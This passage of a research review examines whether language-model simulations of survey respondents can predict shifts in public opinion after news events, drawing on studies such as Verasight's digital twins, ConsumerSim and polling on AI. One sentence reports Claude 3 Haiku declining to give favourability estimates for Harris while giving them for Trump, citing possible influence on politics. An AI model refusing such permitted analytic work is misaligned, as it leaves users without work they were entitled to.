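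### Do old party lines explain the difference?

The two results may differ because extrapolation works when the parties stick to their old positions and fails when their leaders take new ones. Republican leaders' resistance to lockdowns fitted a long-standing preference for personal freedom over government rules, so text from 2019 was a reasonable guide. In 2022, a Democratic president led support for a country at war, so text about liberals and Iraq was misleading.

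The explanation needs some adjustment, because the Ukraine survey found little division. That looks more like Zaller's mainstream pattern, in which leaders broadly agree, than like two parties switching positions. Sanders and colleagues note that a poll some months later might have found the growing division among conservatives. The model failed to anticipate a period of agreement. This may be a common problem, since political writing is mostly about disagreement.

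The errors on COVID-19 don't fit as well. Conservatives' opposition to proof of vaccination was consistent with their opposition to other mandates, yet the model got that divide backwards while getting most of the others right. So even when the parties take familiar positions, a model can base its prediction on the wrong ones. Conservatives have favoured both personal freedom and strict security measures, and a vaccine check at an airport resembles both a restriction on freedom and a security measure.

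The two studies also used different models and scoring methods. Kozlowski and colleagues used a basic text-prediction model and scored only the direction of the partisan divide. Sanders and colleagues used a model that OpenAI had trained further to hold conversations, and compared the levels and distributions of answers. A direction score would have had little to measure on Ukraine, because there was hardly any real partisan divide. If Kozlowski and colleagues had compared percentages, their result might have looked much worse. A proper test of the explanation would apply one model and one scoring method to dozens of events, after independent coders had recorded whether each party's leaders kept to their previous positions.

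Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that existing ideology largely shaped how the pandemic became political, and that Trump's early statements fit a tendency his supporters already had. Their result supports this, but it doesn't show that cues from leaders were unimportant. Leaders and voters draw on the same arguments, so a model trained on those arguments could predict the outcome whether voters followed leaders or leaders followed voters.

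They also suggest that a failed prediction may mark a point where events changed the course of opinion, although they accept that it may simply be an error. Historians can later investigate which it was, but a regulator can't do so on the first morning after an event. Even if the party-line explanation is right, it only helps someone who already knows how the leaders will react.

### Newer models and recent events

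Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has tested simulated respondents in a series of studies. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, and most of the comparisons use its own surveys as the benchmark. But it has described its methods in detail and tried to improve them.

New questions were a weak point from the start. In the first study, GPT-4o-mini was about four points off on approval of President Trump. But on whether to limit local zoning rules so builders could put up more homes, it put the wrong side in the lead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns switched to GPT-5 and added people's voting records and views on tariffs, but this did not reliably help, and the simulation still failed on most novel questions. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris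 and Leff collected questions from outside researchers and put them to 2,000 real adults and a matching simulated sample. Across 52 questions, the average error was 14.5 points per answer option.

For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built the strongest system they could. They took 1,000 people's demographic records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. Verasight calls the results digital twins, but none is built from one real person's own opinions. GPT-5.4 then reasoned step by step about each simulated respondent and gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions.

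The average error was 6.6 points. The table shows some of the questions, and its last column gives the share of simulated responses that would have to change to match the real results. That share is calculated from the published errors and the number of answer options.

| Question | Average error per option (points) | Responses that would have to move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 | 3 |
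| Approval of Trump | 2.1 | 3 |
| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of money? | 4.6 | 7 |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack | 5.4 | 8 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 | 13 |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 | 22 |
| How much have you heard about the strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 | 32 |

An issue's newness doesn't fully explain these errors. The simulation did worse on statehood for Washington, an old proposal, than on the Iran operation. Morris and colleagues find that the system works when party and ideology largely determine the answer, and does poorly when the answer depends on recent news or on issues many people haven't thought about. For example, it is much easier to guess a Republican's view of a Republican president's military operation than to guess whether that person has heard about a particular strike.

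The Venezuela question measures awareness of the US airstrikes of 3 January 2026 and the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. This is close to what Zaller calls reception. The question also comes closest in the study to measuring a shift, because nobody could have heard of the strikes before they happened, so the level of awareness afterwards equals the change. The simulation did worse on this question than on any other. This is only one question, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models are poor at simulating what people don't know.

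The good result on Trump's approval, by contrast, doesn't show that the system can follow changes in opinion. The benchmark pools surveys from May 2025 to March 2026, so it averages out any rise or fall during those ten months. Pollsters also ask about approval so often that a reader of the latest polls could probably have done as well.

Increasing the simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 respondents only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it more, from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

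### Adding the news, or a national estimate

Morris and colleagues tried to make up for a model's missing knowledge of recent events by adding current news to each simulated respondent's prompt, but this made the results considerably worse on most questions. The added material included an estimate of how the whole country would answer, and the model applied that estimate to every individual. If a briefing suggests that 60 per cent of Americans support a suspension, a simulated Democrat and a simulated Republican may both end up with a 60 per cent chance of supporting it. The overall result then matches the briefing, but the differences between people disappear.

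This is weak evidence about news itself, because the researchers supplied the events and the national estimate together. A vendor who left out any mention of national opinion might do better. Studies that build news reports into several rounds of a survey are a better test of whether news helps.

Keeping the national estimate out of the individual prompts worked better. In this version, the researchers had a model research the topic and estimate the national result separately, and then moved the simulated respondents halfway towards it. They converted each probability p into its log-odds, added the same number δ for everyone, and converted the result back:

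new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + δ.

Suppose one simulated respondent has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a suspension and another has a 20 per cent chance, so the average is 50 per cent. If the national estimate is 60 per cent, the target is 55. A δ of about 0.31 moves the average to the target by raising the two probabilities to roughly 85 and 25 per cent, so the two respondents still disagree.

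According to Morris and colleagues, this adjustment helped especially on difficult questions about recent events. But the predicted national reaction then comes partly from the separate estimate rather than from the simulated citizens. If the research turns up a published poll, the system is partly copying the answer, and the regulator has no such poll on the first morning.

The adjustment also moves everybody in the same direction. If the hospital incident made Democrats more favourable to a suspension and Republicans less so, no single δ could reproduce both shifts. If the two shifts cancelled out nationally, δ would be zero and the simulation would show no reaction.

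### Party groups that are too moderate

The simulated party groups were much less accurate than the overall results, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Their answers were too close to an even split, whereas most simulations produce answers that are too lopsided. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The simulated ideologues in Bang, Kim and Min's study were also too uniform within each party.

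Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers collect the answers. Suppose the model gives a Democrat an 80 per cent chance of supporting a suspension and a Republican a 40 per cent chance. If every simulated respondent gives the most likely answer, all the Democrats support it and none of the Republicans do. If the researchers average the probabilities instead, as Verasight did, support is 80 per cent among Democrats and 40 per cent among Republicans. Averaging removes a source of exaggeration, but any excess caution in the model's probabilities then carries over into the results. Verasight encouraged such caution by telling the model in its prompt to expect "don't know" answers from 18 to 35 per cent of people on less familiar policy questions.

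The way Verasight assigned political traits may also matter. It used separate statistical models to predict a person's party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographic and geographic information. In a demographic group where half the people voted for Trump, nearly all the real Republicans did, but a simulated Republican has only about an even chance of being a Trump voter if the vote model doesn't use party as an input. GPT-5.4 then has to answer as a "Republican" whose other traits often conflict with that label, so a moderate answer is reasonable.

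Morris and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for a result they find paradoxical. The simulation did not make Black people, young people or college graduates too evenly divided. Race, age and education come from real census records, so the averages for these groups can be right even when the combinations of political traits are wrong. Wrong combinations would also affect predicted shifts, because a simulated Republican with a Democratic voting record is probably a poor guide to how real Republicans respond when their leaders oppose a suspension.

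Pew Research Center, which doesn't sell simulated respondents, reaches a similar overall conclusion. In its report on tests of digital twins, Smith concludes that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and are especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report treats "timely and topical" questions as a separate subject. Pew has also said that studies find AI estimates less accurate for Republican views than for Democratic ones, which would be a particular concern for a regulator trying to predict a split between the parties.

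### The 2026 Senate elections

Elections give a cleaner test because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the model makes its forecast and doesn't depend on a survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive races. It drew them from a population calibrated to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. GPT-6-sol then estimated how each simulated voter would vote, and the researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

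The forecasts were compared with preliminary returns, using the margin between the two main candidates. An 8-point miss in the margin means each candidate's share is off by about 4 points.

| | Simulation | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

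The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. It combines a lean that affects all the races with errors that differ from race to race. Removing the lean leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. The simulation leaned further towards the Republicans and was also somewhat worse at predicting how the races differed from one another. With only 14 races, the difference of one correct winner means very little.

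Verasight also compared the simulated voters with subgroup results from a large survey of real voters. The simulation usually got the direction of demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79, but underestimated their size. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Past votes and party labels are less informative about these people, so the model had less to extrapolate from.

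The November vote measures support at one point in time, but the 2024 election gives a natural starting point for measuring change. The simulation's voters came from a population matched to the 2024 result, so its lean towards the Republicans may mean that it underestimated how far people had moved since then. That can't be the whole explanation, because the polls leaned the same way, and some voters may have changed their minds in the five weeks before the vote. Comparing the simulation with a no-change baseline that repeats each state's 2024 margin would show whether GPT-6-sol had anticipated any of the movement.

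## Can simulations predict the shift when they are told the news?

The model has no information about the hospital incident, but the vendor can put the story in the prompt. The vendor could give a news article to half of its simulated citizens and nothing to the other half, then compare their answers. Survey experiments on real people work the same way, and they provide the best evidence so far that simulated respondents can predict a change in opinion.

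### Predicting survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide participants into groups, show each group a different text or no text, and ask everyone the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. If 56 per cent of people who read about the hospitals support a suspension, compared with 50 per cent of those who read nothing, the effect is 6 percentage points.

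*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how such a sample would respond to each text, then compared the simulated groups to predict the effects. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters. GPT-4 might have learned some published results from its training text, but its accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, whose results it couldn't have seen. The later version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

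This ability seems to have appeared quite suddenly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models and 119 human experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.87, GPT-4's at 0.89 and GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. A vendor's record with one model is therefore a poor guide to what another can do.

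Further training helps too. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. The training made their best model's predictions 36 per cent better aligned with the real distribution of answers in studies entirely new to the model.

A high correlation shows that a model can distinguish strong messages from weak ones, but not that it predicts the size of their effects correctly. If three articles move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a simulation predicts 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is a perfect 1. Something close to this happened with the news stories in Bang, Kim and Min's study. The regulator could therefore use such a simulation to predict which of two stories will do more to raise support for a suspension, and still be badly wrong about how many people will change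 their minds.

Models also have more trouble predicting how reactions differ between groups than predicting the average reaction. *The AI interviewer* describes a project in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects, meaning the average differences between conditions, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. If the hospital story moves Democrats more than Republicans, that is an interaction, and the regulator would want to know about it. GPT-4 also distorted the sizes of the effects.

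### Why an event is harder than an experiment

As in Barber and Pope's experiment, everyone in the treatment group gets the text, so reception is close to 1 for both real and simulated participants. A match between their answers is good evidence that the model can predict acceptance, but not that it can predict who hears the news.

An experiment also usually shows each person one message. After the hospital incident, the same person might see the story, the company's apology, the governor's speech and a doctor on television explaining that most of the records have been recovered. Each side responds to the other, and a response may reach different people from the original claim. Researchers measure an experiment's effect within minutes, before participants have forgotten the text or argued about it with anyone. They also know exactly what participants read, whereas a forecaster on the first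 morning has to guess what the news coverage will be by Friday.

Field experiments, which measure behaviour in ordinary life, come somewhat closer to real events. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78 per cent accuracy on 276 of them from the economics literature. Their system was less accurate on experiments about complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. That is a concern for the hospital case, where part of the public's reaction will depend on whom people think it is fair to blame. Researchers also still control the treatment in a field experiment, and no opposing politician is trying to counter it.

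### What happens if every simulated citizen reads the article

In the earlier example of three awareness groups, pasting the news into every prompt raises the predicted share of opponents who change their minds from about 0.20 to 0.48. It also makes the least aware group, rather than the middle one, the most likely to change.

| Awareness | Real change | Everyone reads the article | Same, shrunk to the right average |
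|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| High | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the simplest correction, multiplying every predicted change by 0.415. This makes the average right, but the simulation still predicts the largest shift among the least aware people. The vendor would also have to know the multiplier in advance, and it depends on how much coverage a story gets. With the heavy coverage in the earlier example, 39% of real opponents change their minds and the right multiplier is about 0.82. A vendor who had learned 0.415 from stories with less coverage would predict only about half of the shift.

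A better remedy is to withhold the article from some of the simulated citizens. Suppose the vendor simulates 300 opponents of a suspension, 100 at each level of awareness. It gives the article to 20 of the least aware, 60 of the middle group and 95 of the most aware, chosen at random. If the model gets acceptance rates right, 16, 30 and 14 of them respectively change their minds, which is correct overall and for each group. The vendor can also vary the headline by which channel a simulated citizen watches, giving some viewers a story about a scandal and others one about government overreach.

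But the 20, 60 and 95 would have to come from a quick survey of real people, since models are poor at guessing who has heard the news. The regulator might then reasonably ask why the vendor doesn't add a question about the suspension to that survey. Simulation would still be useful for questions the survey had no room for, such as how people would respond to ten different versions of the order.

### Agents that pass the news to each other

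Many people will hear about the hospitals from a friend or a post instead of an article. To represent this, some researchers put simulated people, called agents, into an artificial social network where they write posts, read each other's and update their opinions. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes one such platform, OASIS, which has used one million agents to simulate how information spreads and groups polarize.

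*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system of this kind. Its 100 agents had political leanings and activity based on Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election. For 21 simulated days, the agents discussed immigration, civil rights, nuclear energy and a state benefit for people in poverty. At the end of each day, the model updated each active agent's opinion on the topics it had discussed, on a scale from −1 (strongly opposed) to +1 (strongly in favour).

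The researchers compared the results with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for social influence:

new opinion = s × (average opinion of one's contacts) + (1 − s) × (one's original opinion).

The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how easily a person is influenced. Someone with an s of 0.4 who starts at −0.5 on suspending AI products, and whose friends average +0.5, would move to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or −0.1. Their original opinion continues to count, so they don't end up simply agreeing with their friends.

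The agents' opinions moved in broadly the directions the formula predicted, but in sudden steps rather than gradually. On civil rights, the supporters of one coalition moved to full approval while the other three groups did not move. Across topics, opinions tended to drift towards neutral, whichever language model, starting network or type of feed the researchers used. A regulator who ran such a network after the hospital incident could therefore see opposition to a suspension soften and attribute the change to the news, when it might have happened anyway.

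None of this has much bearing on real opinion yet, because Composta and colleagues compared opinion change only with the formula, not with polls of Italians during the campaign. They did compare who replied to whom, and how toxic the replies were, with the real Twitter data, but most of those correlations were not statistically significant. Each was calculated from only 4 or 12 numbers, so this is weak evidence either way. Earlier research that they review also suggests that agents tend to converge on accurate information unless researchers give them a bias towards what they already believe. In a real public, though, an accurate report about the hospitals might convince one party and annoy the other.

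### A simulation that has to decide whether to react

The most thorough test of a simulation that receives the news concerns consumer confidence, or how people feel about their own finances and the wider economy. This topic is useful, though unrelated to AI policy, because surveys have asked the same questions every month for decades and the answers respond to events. In the United States, the University of Michigan combines five questions into an index, covering people's finances compared with a year ago, their expected finances, business conditions over the next year and the next five years, and whether it is a good time to buy major household goods.

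*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConsumerSim, a system built to predict how this index moves. Each simulated household starts with the record of a real person from an earlier Michigan survey, including that person's answers. The researchers then prepare two summaries of the economy, one for the day of the interview and one for 30 days before. These contain general figures such as gasoline prices and unemployment, front-page stories from *The New York Times*, and details that matter to that household, such as share prices for someone who owns shares. A third of households get both the general figures and the news, a third get only the figures and a third get only the news, to roughly reflect how people differ in the information they see.

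The language model, gpt-6-luna, receives the two summaries without dates and in random order. For each survey question, it picks the one that is better for the household and labels the difference large, small or absent. Most households still keep their old answer. If the difference is large, a household has a base chance of 30 per cent of changing its answer in the direction indicated. If it is small, the chance is 2.25 per cent, and with no difference it is zero. The chance also depends on how much other households with the same party and a similar income agree.

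The typical error rose from 3.8 to 24.5 index points when households rated a single month directly instead of comparing two summaries. This supports running a simulation both with and without the news. The fixed chances of changing an answer work much like the multiplier in the table above. Both correct the size of the reaction without identifying which people missed the news.

Removing the simulated households' identities barely changed the national forecast, with the typical error rising from 3.84 to 3.85 points. But it made predictions of how groups would move apart much less accurate, reducing their average correlation with the real changes from 0.34 to 0.09. About 200 households were enough to forecast the national index, while comparisons between groups kept improving up to about 1,200.

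### Its record on past events

From July 2014 to September 2026, ConsumerSim's typical error for the US index was 3.69 points, compared with 4.20 for the no-change baseline. This gives a skill score of 1 − 3.69²/4.20², or 0.23. The researchers chose the system's settings using data up to the end of 2022, and its skill in the months after that was 0.13, still better than assuming no change. When they gave the same model the same news and asked it to forecast the index directly, its error was 4.29, slightly worse than assuming no change.

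Large moves matter most to a regulator facing a crisis. Lin and colleagues report that ConsumerSim captured 46 per cent of the ten largest monthly moves, while the best statistical method captured 8 per cent. Their event-by-event figures show that much of this success comes from the start of the pandemic.

| Largest monthly moves | Average size of the move | ConsumerSim's average error |
|---|---|---|
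| March and April 2020 | 14.6 | 4.0 |
| Four others before 2023 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Four from 2023 onwards | 8.6 | 7.3 |

The no-change baseline's error equals the size of the move, and outside those two months ConsumerSim's error was only about a sixth smaller. In June 2025, when confidence jumped by 8.5 points after a truce over tariffs, ConsumerSim predicted almost none of the rise, and its error was 8.4 points.

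ConsumerSim may have done well in 2020 because the prices and headlines of that spring left little doubt about the direction. The model may also have learned in training what happened. Removing the dates didn't hide the period, since the model could identify the exact month from an undated summary 81 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues checked whether memorisation helped. In the 67 months whose index value the model could reproduce to within a point, ConsumerSim was no better than assuming no change. Its whole advantage came from the other 80 months, the opposite of what one would expect if it were copying memorised values. That is fairly reassuring, although a model could have learned that people panicked in April 2020 without memorising the index value.

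### The panel of September to November 2026

To rule out the model's memory altogether, the researchers followed real people through events that happened after its knowledge cutoff. They published their plan in advance and interviewed American adults online in three waves, starting on 25 September, 23 October and 20 November 2026. Of the 1,999 people in the first wave, 1,034 answered all five confidence questions in every wave. The first four weeks were fairly quiet. The next four included the midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress, and a fall in the stock market.

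Each person's simulated counterpart started from that person's September answers, demographic details and economic circumstances. ConsumerSim then received economic figures and headlines from *The Guardian* up to the start of each later wave, but none of the people's later answers. So it had news of the election result when it made its November forecast, and the test was whether it could predict people's reactions to that news.

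The primary outcome was the change in each person's confidence from September to November. Moving one answer from neutral to favourable raises a person's score on this index by about 15 points, so individual scores fluctuate a lot.

| Forecast of each person's change | Typical error (points) | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.1 | 0 |
| ConsumerSim | 27.7 | 0.09 |
| ConsumerSim with psychological traits added | 28.1 | 0.06 |
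| Drift back towards the average | 25.1 | 0.25 |

ConsumerSim slightly beat the no-change baseline. The method in the last row uses no language model and relies on regression to the mean: people who give unusually gloomy answers once tend to give more ordinary ones next time. The comparison is a little unfair because this method used other participants' November answers, which ConsumerSim did not have. But a vendor could estimate the same tendency from older panels, so it would be a sensible baseline to ask for.

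Lin and colleagues therefore also checked whether ConsumerSim could predict who would change more among people who had started with the same confidence. The correlation was 0.089. They shuffled the predictions 1,000 times among people with similar starting points, and only one shuffle did as well, so the result is probably not luck. But the squared correlation is 0.008, so the predictions account for less than 1 per cent of the remaining differences between people.

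As one would expect, the correlation was higher in the month of the election and the market fall (0.059) than in the quiet first month (0.005). It was close to zero among people who followed economic news less than once a week, and 0.107 among those who followed it more often. This difference fits Zaller's account, because a simulation that always gets the news can't match people who don't. But only 222 participants followed the news that rarely, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

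Adding people's optimism, worries about income and other traits to the prompt made the language model's predictions worse. When an ordinary statistical model trained on the real changes was given the same information, its correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.168. The traits evidently help to predict who will change, but the language model failed to use them.

### Groups were easier than individuals

ConsumerSim did far better at predicting how groups would move relative to each other. For 14 pairs of groups, such as homeowners and renters, it predicted how much the gap between them would change. The predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, and the direction was right for 13 of the 14 pairs. In five pairs, the real gap changed by more than sampling error could easily explain.

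| Gap in confidence | Real change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats minus Republicans | +11.2 | +18.3 |
| Democrats minus independents | +7.6 | +10.9 |
| Shareholders minus others | −5.2 | −7.8 |
| Large savings minus small savings | −7.7 | −6.4 |
| Men minus women | −5.3 | −3.6 |

The skill on these five gaps is about 0.76, which is very good, but choosing gaps that clearly moved favors the simulation over the no-change baseline. This is the strongest result so far for a simulation predicting real shifts after news that its model couldn't have learned in training.

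ConsumerSim exaggerated the partisan split, as one would expect from simulated ideologues. The gap between the parties widened by 11 points in reality and 18 in the simulation, making the predicted widening more than 60 per cent too large. Much of the pattern would also have been easy to guess. Anyone who knows that people feel better about the economy when their own party wins could have predicted the first two rows, and the third follows from a falling stock market. Without the comparisons involving party, the correlation drops to 0.77, so ConsumerSim did more than apply a party rule. It is hard to say how much more, because the study didn't compare ConsumerSim with such a rule or with human forecasters.

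The gap between the two groups also hides any error that both groups share. The regulator deciding on a suspension needs to know the overall shift as well as the gap.

A bigger obstacle is that the regulator's vendor would lack two kinds of data that ConsumerSim had. ConsumerSim started from answers the same people had given to the same questions before the news. The researchers also used years of monthly results to work out that 30 per cent of households should respond to a large change. The same method gave 12 per cent for Japan and 2 per cent for the European Union, partly because the surveys use different scales. Nobody has a comparable record for questions about suspending AI products, and choosing 30 per cent instead of 2 per cent would make the predicted shift up to 15 times larger.

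### Daily estimates during the 2024 campaign

Letting a model look up the news is much easier than building something like ConsumerSim. Parikh and colleagues compared models' daily estimates of Harris's and Trump's favourability with the polls, and only some versions of the models could search the web.

Web search did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the polls, and live news had not helped in Verasight's trial either. The versions with search changed their answers more often but kept the same lean towards Harris. For Trump, Claude Sonnet with web access gave a different figure almost every day, while GPT-4o gave the same one throughout. For Harris, many models repeated a figure for several days and then switched to another.

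A model without web access should produce a flat line, because it receives no new information from one day to the next. GPT-4o's constant figure for Trump is in effect the no-change baseline, with a skill of exactly zero. Changes in the estimates of a model with search are harder to interpret, because they could reflect the news or just a different set of search results. Parikh and colleagues didn't match the changes to debates or other events, so we can't tell from their results which it was. The results do show that access to news does not by itself make a model track opinion.

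The models also sometimes refused to answer. Claude 3 Haiku gave percentages for Trump but not for Harris, citing the risk of influencing political outcomes. A simulation that refuses to answer sensitive questions would be a nuisance to a regulator, since a crisis tends to raise them.

### Changes over years

Slow changes in values raise similar problems. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) predicted how 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States would answer the World Values Survey, using each group's answers from about six years earlier and a selection of major events since. Without extra training, one model, Qwen3-14B, improved its score for the Chinese groups from 60 to 67 out of 100 when the prompt included the earlier answers, and to 72 when it also included three relevant events.

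Giving the model three randomly chosen events lowered the score to 50, well below the score with no events. Irrelevant news can evidently change a model's answers, which is another reason for the regulator to ask for a trial run with an unrelated story.

The gains from history may be less impressive than they look. Each group's "answer" is the option that most of its members chose, which can stay the same for years even if support falls from 80 per cent to 55. A forecast that copied the previous answer might therefore do well, but the main comparison is with a model given neither the history nor the events. The models may also have learned about the survey results in training, since the surveys they were asked to predict date from 2017 and 2018.

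Kim and Lee compared their system with simple trend lines when filling gaps in the General Social Survey. Across all the questions, its average error was 3.8 points and that of the best trend line was 3.0. The language model did better when there was little history. With only two earlier results, its error was 4.7 points, against 5.5 for the trend line. But for questions missing from the training data altogether, as a new question about suspending an AI product would be, only 17.5 per cent of its estimates came within 5 points of the truth. The system also relied little on the year an answer came from. Scrambling the years hardly reduced its accuracy, whereas scrambling the information about the person or the question reduced it a lot.

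Bigger models may not solve this soon. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on a study that has followed the same Americans since 1986. The models predicted people's answers in 2019 from their answers in earlier waves, and the best was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that gaining another 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power for training, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 per cent. Predictions of opinion at a single moment improved much faster with scale, at least for countries that feature heavily in English-language text. These estimates are for models that have had only their initial training. Newer systems that can search the web and have been further trained to reason step by step could improve faster.

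## How does opinion about AI move, and what would a simulation miss?

The regulator's question is about AI, but most tests so far have covered other subjects, such as elections, wars and consumer confidence. To adjust a simulation for questions about AI, a vendor would need a record of how opinion about AI has moved, and that record is short. Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-run trends, points out that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare because most surveys measure opinion at a single moment.

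### One jump in five years

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full series in percentages. The 2021 question included a short definition of AI.

| Poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
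|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew's December poll began 12 days later. Concern was hardly higher than a year before. The 14-point rise came within the next eight months, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers called for a pause in AI development. Pew didn't ask the question in between, so the series can't show which of these events mattered, or whether opinion moved suddenly or gradually. A forecast of no change in concern after ChatGPT's release would have looked right in December and badly wrong by the summer.

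Since 2023 the series has hardly moved. The no-change baseline would have missed by 1, 1 and 2 points, which is within sampling error (the June 2026 poll had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points). So a vendor who tested a simulation on these three years could not show that it beat the baseline, or learn whether it could have predicted the jump.

About 3 per cent of the people Pew originally tries to recruit answer a poll like this one, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). Pew weights the answers to correct for this. Any remaining error affects the results of a single poll more than the change between polls, provided the same sorts of people are missing each time.

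### Steady totals, moving groups

Answers to other questions changed while answers to Pew's held steady. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 per cent expected more harm, 38 per cent expected more good, and 18 per cent gave no opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews with 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026, reports that 55 per cent expected more harm, 34 per cent expected more good, and 11 per cent gave no opinion. Gallup asks a similar question with Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026.

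These results are compatible with Pew's, because a person who was already more concerned than excited can become much gloomier without changing their answer to Pew's question. All three pollsters also found more people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share rose from 64 to 71 per cent at Pew between August 2024 and June 2026, from 56 to 70 per cent at Quinnipiac in eleven months, and from 73 to 79 per cent at Gallup in a year. This change is better established than any change in people's general attitude to AI. No single event explains it. People's own experience of AI may have contributed as well as news, since Quinnipiac found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent over the same eleven months.

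Gallup's series also shows that opinion can shift within an age group while the total stays steady. The share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023 and almost the same in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 per cent to 47, taking them from 10 points below the figure for all adults to 8 points above it. A simulation that had learned from older text that young people welcome new technology would probably predict that they are less negative than the public as a whole, although this is an inference and not a test result.

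Concern about AI has also shifted by ideology. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. A vendor relying on the three-year-old poll would start with almost no divide and miss the current 17-point gap.

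### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

*Anthropic researcher quits, says AI firms are ‘gambling with our lives’* (Sunil, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence despite the danger to humanity. A surge of attention to AI risk followed. The news is about the closest recent parallel to the hospital incident because it was a sudden story about AI, with a known date, that many people could have heard about within days.

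Several pollsters published results that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) covered a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half said that slowing down would be good. But we can only tell whether the resignation changed opinion by comparing these results with answers to the same questions from before it.

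In a Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 per cent in its March poll. The share expecting more good was 34 per cent both times. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the difference is 3.3 × √2, or 4.7 points, so the real change in the share expecting more harm could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. A large increase since March is therefore unlikely, but there could have been a small one, or a rise in September that cancelled out a fall over the summer.

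The question is also a poor match for the event. Coxon was warning about human extinction, and somebody could take that warning seriously while still finding AI useful at work. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But its March release has no such question, so we can't calculate a change between the two.

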